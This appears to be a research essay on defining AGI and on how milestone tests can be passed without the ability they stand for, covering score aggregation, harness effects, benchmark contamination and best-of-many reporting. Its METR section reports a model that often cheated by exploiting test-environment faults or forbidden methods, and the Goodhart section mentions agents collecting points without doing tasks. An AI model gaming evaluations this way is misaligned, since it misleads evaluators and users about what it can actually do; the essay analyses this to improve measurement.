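This system's average is above the pass mark of 70, even though by tomorrow it would forget what a colleague taught it today. Its other four scores exceed 70 by a total of 85 points, which more than offsets the 65 points by which its memory score falls short. The share of tests passed also hides how low the memory score is, because a 5 and a 69 each count as one failed test.

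A system that scored 69 on everything would fail under all four rules, although it might be much more useful in a job that needs all five skills.

Judging a system by its lowest score gives the same verdict here as requiring it to pass every test, because every test has the same pass mark. The lowest score also serves as an overall score that rises as the weakest skill improves. Requiring a pass on every test lets the examiner set a different pass mark for each skill.

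An examiner can also raise a system's average score without changing the system. If the examiner splits mathematics into five tests and the system gets full marks on each, its average rises from 74 to 86 and its share of tests passed from 80% to 89%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which proposes a way to judge claims about AGI, therefore gives credit to definitions that take their list of skills from an existing theory. Under such a definition, a company can't drop the skills its system lacks without announcing a revision. The examiner still has to disclose how they adapted and weighted the tests.

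Requiring a pass on every test closes this loophole but fails some systems that should pass. A system that passes each of ten tests 95% of the time, independently, passes all ten only 60% of the time. With twenty tests, it passes them all only 36% of the time. One badly chosen test can also block a system that has every ability people care about. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, points out that an AI might threaten national security and still not count as AGI because it can't fold clothes or drive a car. They would base policy on three specific abilities instead: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research.

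### Generality depends on the choice of tasks

Equal weights are only one option. A company that mostly needs reports might weight the invented system's skills at 40% for writing, 25% for planning, 20% for knowledge, 10% for mathematics and 5% for memory, which gives an average of 86. Someone who wants a personal assistant might give 40% to memory, 30% to planning, 20% to writing and 10% to knowledge, which lowers the average to 52. With a pass mark of 70, the system is general enough for the company but not for that person.

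*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) formalizes this argument. It treats AGI as a property of a system relative to a set of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a way of scoring performance and a resource budget, and proves that the same system can be AGI under one distribution and not under another. The proof uses one task the system does well and one it does badly, with the required score set between the two results. The system is then AGI if all the probability is on the first task, but not if it is all on the second.

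The example of the company and the assistant shows that ordinary differences in need can have the same effect as a distribution with only one task, which nobody would use. Majumdar concludes that "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks and how often each comes up.

He also proves that, for a finite list of tasks, the lowest average that any choice of weights can produce equals the score on the worst task. In the invented example, an examiner gets this lowest average, 5, by giving all the weight to memory. A system that has to reach 70 under every possible weighting therefore has to reach 70 on every task, so people who don't trust whoever sets the weights can use the minimum score instead of an average.

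Majumdar overstates his result when he claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can remove a system's AGI status. His proof needs a change larger than the failure rate the definition tolerates. If a definition allows failure on 5% of tasks and the system currently fails on none, moving 4% of the probability to tasks it can't do leaves it within the limit. A definition with some tolerance can therefore withstand small disagreements about which tasks matter, though not large ones.

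### What counts as "most" work?

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The verdict depends on the share of tasks at which a system outperforms humans, and only economically valuable tasks count. Because the tasks come from work that people already pay for, a company can't fill the list with puzzles that suit its model.

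Sarma and colleagues note that the charter leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. "Most" could refer to a majority of tasks, jobs, hours or wages. If AI outperformed people at 60 of 100 kinds of work, but those 60 accounted for only 30% of wages, it would meet the definition when measured by kinds of work but not by wages. The wording also doesn't exclude physical work, so AI might need robots to outperform people at more than half of all work.

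Counting by pay is also a problem because AI can change what work is worth. Suppose AI can do work that makes up 60% of all pay, and competition then cuts the price of that work by 90%. Its share of the total falls to 13%, because it now earns 6 for every 40 earned by other work. At the new prices, AI no longer does most economically valuable work, even though its abilities haven't changed. Using wages from a fixed year would avoid this error.

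"Outperform humans" doesn't specify which humans to compare a system with either. Sarma and colleagues' own definition requires performance "at or above human level", which a system could reach by only equalling people.

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) set out in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, is more precise about the comparator. It rates systems by depth, meaning how well they perform, and by breadth, meaning how widely. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of ways to classify AI agents, lists most of the thresholds for depth:

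| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Breadth has only two values, narrow and general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, explains that a Competent AGI has to reach the percentile set for that level on most tasks. The model behind ChatGPT reached only the Emerging level.

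"Most" allows large gaps here too. If it means more than half, a system at the 60th percentile on 55% of tasks and worse than an untrained person on the other 45% would be a Competent AGI. Yet the same rule is very demanding by human standards, because nobody matches the median skilled translator, accountant, programmer and radiologist in all four jobs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to treating breadth as all or nothing and proposed five levels for it, including one for systems that can handle the majority of human cognitive domains.

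### A profile instead of a score

Google DeepMind's later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), scores each cognitive faculty separately and doesn't combine the scores. It divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. An evaluator would give the same private tests to the AI and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The score for each faculty is the percentage of people the AI outperforms.

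Burnell and colleagues argue that a system with a serious weakness in any one faculty probably can't do some real-world tasks that most people can. A profile of scores across the faculties shows where that weakness is, which a single average would conceal. They say a system above the human median in all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. They don't specify a profile at which a system becomes AGI.

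Scoring above the median in every faculty is much harder than being as capable overall as the median person. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. If scores follow a normal distribution and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, one person in 11 would be. A definition that required at least a median score in every faculty would therefore exclude most of the people whose scores set the median.

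Nobody can build a full profile of a model's cognitive faculties with existing tests. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good tests for other faculties are public, so models may have trained on them.

### Ten domains and a zero for memory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) combines ten domains of ability into a single score. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

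| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The memory storage tests check whether a system can keep what it has recently learned. For example, a user might ask it to summarise the ending of a novel draft they showed it yesterday, or to apply a formatting rule they agreed on earlier in the week. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on these tests. GPT-5's total score was still more than double GPT-4's, because gains in other skills can raise the total a long way while memory stays at zero.

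Hendrycks and colleagues warn that, under their definition, a system could score 90 in total with zero for memory storage and would then have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the full profile of scores. A system with such a gap would not count as AGI under their definition, which requires a score of 100 and therefore full marks in every domain. But if a contract or forecast counted 90 points as AGI, a system with no long-term memory could qualify.

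Requiring full marks risks setting the standard too high. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100 points represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, rather than someone with a college degree. The list includes calculus, art history, mental rotation and keeping a musical beat, and many graduates would lose points on at least one of these. An AI as versatile as an ordinary graduate would therefore fall short, even though the definition mentions "a well-educated adult". The definition also leaves out physical skills.

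The zero for memory depends partly on whether the test counts the harness, the software around the model. A model can use it to keep notes in a file, search old conversations or reread a long record of its work. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that very long inputs are expensive to process, can overload the model's attention and won't be enough for tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Burnell and colleagues would instead test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They accept that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on its harness.

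An evaluator could settle much of this by testing how well the system performs. If a system with a notebook can apply on Friday what it learned on Monday, as reliably as a person and at a reasonable cost, there is little reason to disqualify it for using the notebook. The test should include large numbers of facts, since a system that copes with five may fail with five thousand.

The scores in *A Definition of AGI* stop at GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Anyone can score newer models, because the definition describes tasks rather than a fixed set of questions and people can grade the answers by hand. Because grading by hand requires judgment, two graders may give the same model different totals.

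### Penalising the gaps

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a score that falls when abilities are uneven. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, the result is

((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. At p = 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. At p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls without limit, it approaches the lowest score. The invented system with a memory score of 5 gets 74, 51, 20 and 5 respectively under these four versions.

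Fourati averages the results for all values of the exponent p from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. The ordinary averages he starts from are 27% and 58%. His figure for GPT-5 is one point higher than the one in the current version of *A Definition of AGI*. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would have an ordinary average of 90% but would score just under 40% on Fourati's measure.

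This does what he intends, but the result depends heavily on how he handles zeros. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive floor. GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% would otherwise be zero. With the current domain scores, a floor of one thousandth of full marks gives about 31%, one millionth gives 15% and one billionth gives 8%. The data provide no basis for choosing among these floors.

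The measure also reacts strongly to small gains in the weakest skill. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% instead of 0% for memory storage but is otherwise the same. With the current scores, the ordinary average would rise from 57% to 60%, while the geometric mean would rise from 15% to 54%. That jump is reasonable if the lack of memory was holding back everything else, but badly misleading if a company had only trained its model for the memory test.

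Fourati's evidence that his measure is closer to the truth is thin. He notes that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and that these results are closer to his measure's 24% than to 58%. For GPT-4, he uses a different benchmark. Percentages on unrelated tests have no common scale, so their closeness may be a coincidence.

His breakdown of the individual domains is more useful. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning includes a zero for adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback. Using a geometric mean within the domain lowers the 70% to 19% or 5%, depending on the weights. Averages can therefore hide gaps within a domain as well as between domains, so an examiner who requires a minimum score must first decide how finely to divide the skills.

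### Two lists of tests on Metaculus

A simpler way to limit how far strong skills can make up for weak ones is to require both a high average and a minimum score on each part. The forecasting website Metaculus does this in one criterion of its question about the first general AI system. The system must average 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and score at least 75% in each subject.

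Two long-running Metaculus questions about AGI both require a single system to meet all four listed criteria and be integrated enough to, for example, explain its own answers.

| Question | Criterion | Condition of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell AI from human by text, of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver award | The contest last ran in 2019 |
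| Weakly general AI | Score 90% on a robust Winograd challenge, which tests what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | Obsolete: a model passed 90% on the original challenge in 2019 |
| Weakly general AI | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Models are far above this level, but outsiders can't check the training data |
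| Weakly general AI | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Usable, if someone runs it on a general system |
| General AI | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | Usable, if someone organises it |
| General AI | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions, using suitable robotic parts | Usable, and the only physical test |
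| General AI | Reach the two MMLU marks | Largely obsolete: leading models passed the 90% average in 2024 |
| General AI | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a 2021 programming benchmark, at the first attempt | Largely obsolete: developers have moved on to harder tests |

Sarma and colleagues think that Metaculus's criteria set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI. They suggest that forecasts on such questions are earlier than those in expert surveys partly because a checkable target has to be narrow. In 2020, the Metaculus community's median forecast for AGI was about 2070. By early 2026, it was about 2033.

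Narrow criteria can also delay a question's resolution. The limit on SAT exams was presumably meant to stop a system from passing by memorisation, but modern models learn from much of the internet, and their developers rarely list what is in the training data. A model that could solve every problem on a new SAT paper might still fail this criterion, or nobody might be able to verify whether it passed. The Loebner contest has ended, but the criterion refers to a type of test, so a system could still meet it if someone organised an equivalent.

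Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast date for weakly general AI moved later, even though models improved. One explanation is that forecasters were increasingly predicting when someone would run the required tests and announce the result, rather than when a model would be able to pass. The question is when someone will have devised, tested and publicly announced such a system, and no company gains much by testing its best model on a 1984 video game and under the rules of a defunct contest.

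This is an inference from the criteria and the direction of the change, and the forecasters have not established it. Different people may have joined the question, or some forecasters may have become more doubtful about the ability itself. But the paperwork explanation would account for the observed pattern. If a forecaster believes that the ability already exists and that each year brings a 30% chance of someone completing the tests, the median is always about two years away. Each year without a result then moves the median a year later, however good the models become. Metaculus could separate doubt about the ability from delay in testing by also asking when a system will be able to pass the tests if someone runs them.

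### Every task and every occupation

Sarma and colleagues cite survey dates of 2047 and 2116 from AI Impacts, a research group that asks AI researchers separate questions about machines outperforming people at every task and about the automation of every occupation.

| Survey year | Median date for every task | Median date for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
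| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Both definitions require machines to pass every test, but the answers put "every task" decades before "every job". "Every task" looks at least as demanding, because an occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task better than people should also be able to do every job.

Slow adoption by employers shouldn't account for the gap, because AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both milestones. Perhaps "every occupation" makes people think of the last jobs to be automated, such as surgeon or priest, while "every task" makes them think of the short exercises used to test AI. Respondents may also believe that a job involves more than its tasks, such as taking responsibility for the result.

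The gap shrank by 35 years in a single year, which makes a settled view about the difference between tasks and jobs unlikely.

### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

In September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, and some people claimed that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, disputed this, according to the business publication Expansión. The most striking evidence for the claim was Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, where it scored 99.9% with one harness and 62.7% with another. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, said it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

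Calling Astra AGI because of this result amounts to defining general intelligence by one test, as the ability to work out new tasks without instructions. That definition is defensible, since a system that could learn anything would eventually acquire the other skills. But the games would have to be representative of everything else people learn, and a perfect score doesn't establish that they are.

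Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* with Hendrycks and others. *A Definition of AGI* requires full marks in ten domains and counts the ARC-AGI challenge as part of on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 already had 7 of the 10 points. Perfect on-the-spot reasoning would therefore raise GPT-5's total only from 57 to 60. Whether or not Marcus had this definition in mind, Astra's result on the games can't meet it, because the games don't test whether the system remembers last week's conversation or can keep a beat.

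They also don't settle the matter under OpenAI's charter, which concerns paid work. OpenAI's figures on how often people had to step in during its agents' research tasks are more relevant, and they are hard to reconcile with the charter's phrase "highly autonomous". Those figures cover earlier models and only one occupation, so Astra might do better.

Levels of AGI has the easiest definition to meet. Astra would be a Competent AGI if it matched the median skilled adult on most tasks, even if it had no long-term memory. To check this, an evaluator would have to draw a fair sample of tasks from many occupations and give the same tasks to people who do them for a living.

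## How can a test be passed without the ability it stands for?

A fair sample of tasks would prevent false passes from hand-picked tests, but an AI can still pass without the ability if it is measured against a weak comparator, it breaks the rules, the answers were in its training data, or someone repeats the test until the AI passes. All of these problems affected well-known tests in 2025 and 2026, and in most cases the published numbers show how much the result depended on the test.

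### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a proxy can diverge from the goal it stands for. With AI milestones, the goal is the ability being tested and the proxy is the test score.

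- **Regressional.** Selecting for a high score also selects for luck, so the top scorer among 20 equally good models looks better than it is.
- **Extremal.** The link between score and ability breaks outside the range where people observed it, as when two-minute computer tasks rank weak agents correctly but don't show which strong agent can do an afternoon's work.
- **Causal.** Pushing up the score leaves the ability unchanged because both depended on something else. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers tend to be long, but rewarding a model for length produces longer answers that are no better.
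- **Adversarial.** Someone with different goals acts on the proxy, as when an AI agent finds a way to collect points without doing the task.

The regressional effect is the easiest to calculate. If a score is the sum of ability and random error, and both are normally distributed, then

expected ability above average = score above average × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of ability among the models and E is the variance of the error. If the two are equal, a model that scores 20 points above average probably has an ability only 10 points above average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers this the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. But the correction requires knowing how large the error is, and Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no imperfect measure escapes the effect altogether.

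Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the relationship between test scores and ability can change suddenly. They are especially worrying for milestones because the systems that might reach one are usually stronger than any that people have checked the test on.

The 2022 paper treated the adversarial variant, in which a model manipulates the measure, as hypothetical. It judged its models too weak to do this but warned that later ones might. By 2026, evaluators faced the problem in practice.

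### Gaming, training pressure and error

Definition gaming is deliberate. A company games the definition if it tries several sets of test conditions and announces only the one under which its model passes, even if every number it publishes is correct.

Ordinary training can produce the same result without anyone intending it. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test made from similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The extra data brought only limited benefits on other tasks. A developer who used such data just because it comes from real users would still end up with a score that overstates the model's general quality.

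Measurement error can occur without intent or pressure. A test can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one, and a weak model can score well by chance.

Someone who sees only the score usually can't tell which of these happened. A company may not know whether its training data contained the answers. A false pass misleads a forecaster just as much whether or not it was deliberate.

### Passing as a teenager

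When Alan Turing proposed the Turing test in 1950, he predicted that in about 50 years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the person after five minutes. Some organisers of later tests turned this forecast into a pass mark of fooling 30% of the judges.

A chatbot called Eugene Goostman reached that mark in June 2014, when it convinced 33% of the judges that it was human at an event the University of Reading organised in London. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in his second language, which gave judges a reason to excuse clumsy English and gaps in its knowledge. It therefore had to pass only for a child with limited English, not for an adult. The organisers stressed that judges could ask about anything, but that freedom matters less when judges have a reason to excuse bad answers. If the test was meant to show the ability to converse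 like an adult, the chatbot passed without it.

Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a stricter version in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each judge talked to a person and an AI side by side for five minutes and then had to choose the human, so an AI as convincing as a person would be chosen half the time. The participants in the 1,023 games were either psychology undergraduates or paid online workers.

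Jones and Bergen tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with and without a persona. The persona was a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, mostly replies in fewer than five words and doesn't know much about the world.

| Judges | GPT-4.5 with persona | GPT-4.5 without persona | ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 69% | 28% | 18% |
| Online workers | 76% | 42% | 27% |
| Both groups | 73% | 36% | 23% |

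Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person almost three times in four when it used the persona, but usually picked the person when it didn't. Under the 30% rule, GPT-4.5 would still have passed overall without the persona, and ELIZA, which follows simple rules, would have missed by only three percentage points among the online workers.

Under the standard that Jones and Bergen used, a machine passes if its win rate is not significantly below 50%, so a machine that wins less than half its games is more likely to pass when the test has fewer games. GPT-4.5 without the persona passed among the online workers, where it won 42% of 76 games. It would have failed with the same win rate over four times as many games. The result with the persona doesn't depend on the small number of games, because the win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups.

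Jones and Bergen say that crediting the persona's writer rather than the model draws "a distinction without a difference", since a developer could train the same behaviour into the model. They also argue that superficial tricks can't fully explain the result, because the AI had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. These arguments are a good defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 can pass as human under narrow conditions: five minutes, judges with no special training and a suitable persona.

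GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test, but this did not prove that it has human-level intelligence. Judges mostly made small talk and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. Some of the most accurate judges decided a witness was human because the witness didn't know something. A model that answered every question correctly might therefore have been identified as a machine, so the test can also fail a model that has the ability.

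### One model, two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same set of ARC-AGI-3 games under two harnesses, which differ mainly in what they let the model keep from one step to the next. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse its earlier work.

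| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the standard harness, and the run was cheaper.

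ARC Prize defends the lower figure because every company's model gets the same minimal interface, which makes the scores comparable, and because the harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under those conditions. The case for the higher figure is that it measures the model with the memory features its developer built. People who play the games remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so removing a model's earlier reasoning may impose a handicap that the human players didn't have.

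Both figures are legitimate, but they measure different things, so comparing one model's score on one harness with another model's score on a different harness is misleading. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, examines a widely shared comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the standard harness, which TNW had not mentioned when it published the same comparison itself. The fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, both on the standard harness, which is still an eightfold improvement.

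The claim that Astra matches people on this test also depends on the harness. In OpenAI's launch announcement, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize wrote that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels, "effectively reaching human parity". Astra achieved that result with the Provider Adapter harness. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among people who completed it.

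The 99.9% score reflects an ability to work out unfamiliar games, but under narrower conditions than the number suggests. A milestone that required 90% on ARC-AGI-3 without naming a harness would be met or unmet depending on which harness was used. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, so the result does not prove a broader ability.

### When the model breaks the rules

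METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 produced three very different time horizons from one set of runs, depending on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated. The model cheated often, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating from it than from any other public model in the same harness (METR, 2026).

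| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A milestone set at a horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours, would be met only if cheating attempts counted as successes. If those attempts are left out, the estimate is less than a month, but the upper end of its interval is almost six working years.

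Each of the three ways to treat a cheating attempt introduces bias. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it hasn't done. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Excluding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

The usual rule is the most defensible of the three for anyone deciding whether to rely on the model, because an employer who asks for a working program doesn't want a disguised failure. The same rule could falsely reassure someone worried about what the model could do if it tried. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the score depends partly on how firmly the instructions forbid cheating.

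METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems at software and research, based mainly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend. A horizon of hundreds of hours was therefore unproven, and METR thought the model was unlikely to have abilities at that level.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

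### Leaked answers and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. The model reads a description of the problem and changes the code, and it succeeds if its version passes tests that it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

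Most of the flaws cause false fails, as Metaculus's obsolete criteria do. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that its model had trouble solving.

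Such flaws should lower scores, but GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option that the description omitted, but GPT-5.2's reasoning included it because the model had been trained on information about the software's later release. OpenAI also checked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for signs that they had been trained on the benchmark. All three reproduced the original fixes or exact details of the descriptions for some problems.

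The 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Nobody knows how many of them GPT-5.2 solved because of leaked information, but memory alone could produce a gain of this size.

The scores may still reflect ability, since a model that remembers an answer might have found it anyway, and familiarity with a project is useful in real programming too. Companies merge large amounts of AI-written code, so models clearly have the basic ability. But the improvement near the top of the scale is still unproven, and that improvement would decide whether a model had reached a demanding milestone.

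OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement and later withdrew the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI agents and a researcher then audited the tasks and judged 27.4% of them broken, while human engineers put the share at 34.1%.

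If every broken task were impossible, no model could score above 72.6% by the first count or 65.9% by the second. A model that scores 80.3% must therefore have passed some broken tasks. Lenient tests, which accept incomplete solutions, explain only part of this. They affect 4.1% of tasks by the first count and 9.4% by the second, so even if the model passed all of those, it would still need to pass other broken tasks worth about 4 to 5 percentage points to reach its score.

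Some of those passes may be lucky guesses about what a vague description meant. Others may come from copying, which doesn't show that a model can solve the problem itself, however good the code is. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied existing solutions.

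In the audits, tests that reject good work outnumber tests that accept bad work, so a low score may well understate a model's ability. A high score is also suspect, because a model can do best on a faulty test by knowing what its authors wanted.

### Reporting the best of many tries

Suppose a system without the target ability has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck. If it takes the test ten times and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one pass is

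1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

Suppose again that an observer thinks a milestone is 10% likely to have arrived, and that the test detects the ability 90% of the time. A pass on a single try raises the probability to one half. If the company tried ten times and reports only that it passed, the probability rises only to 15%. An observer who doesn't know about the other nine tries will still put it at one half.

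Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and then publish the score of only one. Meta privately tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025.

To see how much luck could affect a model's ranking, Singh and colleagues secretly submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points each way, so the 17-point gap is statistically unremarkable. But a developer allowed to publish only the higher score would have gained four places without improving the model.

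With margins of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above its true level on average. The paper's simulation suggests larger gains because the simulated versions differ in quality, but the paper's figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

Private testing has a reasonable defence. Developers usually finish with several candidate models and have to choose one, and the highest-scoring candidate may really be the best. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, they scored 1,097 and 1,059, and some of that gap could reflect quality. The identical copies did not differ in quality. Whether Meta's highest-scoring version was really the best of its 27 is unproven, because outsiders never saw the scores. Several of the researchers work at Cohere,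 which competes on the same leaderboard, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic.

### A fixed budget and an open one

Repeated tries raise a different problem when every success is genuine. FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI introduced in September 2026, tests whether AI can settle 68 open problems that Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, whose website featured in the mistaken GPT-5 announcement of 2025, chose problems he considered both difficult and important. An answer counts only if its proof passes an automatic check in Lean, so a false proof can't pass by luck.

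Adamczewski and Bloom argue in *FrontierMath Erdős* that earlier AI solutions to open problems were not a systematic study of what AI can do. Their benchmark gives each model one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems (3%) and four other models solved none.

Epoch AI then let Astra try again, with larger budgets and changes to the harness. Over all attempts it solved five.

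| Problem number | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved the two problems from the official run on every attempt. Each solution to the other three cost more than $300, so Astra might never have found them even if the official test had been repeated many times. If the success rates are accurate, Astra would solve about three problems with a single attempt at each under the looser conditions. The figure of five counts every problem it solved at least once.

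The official run cost roughly $20,000, and all attempts together cost more than $220,000, much of it spent on problems that Astra never solved. Someone who heard only about the five successes would not know about the 172 failed attempts, which covered most of the other problems.

Epoch AI says that five is not a benchmark score. It had good reasons to publish the extra solutions, since a proof of an open problem is worth having however many attempts it took, and the repeats show how much results vary. AI could solve all five problems, but it solved three of them only at a higher cost and not on every attempt. All five should therefore count towards a milestone defined by whether AI "can" solve a problem, but only two should count if the milestone sets a limit of $300.

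By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. The count doesn't give a success rate comparable with Astra's 3%, because the outside attempts had no common budget and some of the solvers may have been people. The published proofs will also end up in the training data of later models, so Epoch AI plans to compare those models only on problems that were still unsolved when their training data ended.

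The strict protocol can also produce false fails. A model might find a correct argument and run out of money before translating it into Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane, the written proof took 18 pages. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the written proof could cite.

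### Marks for unfinished work

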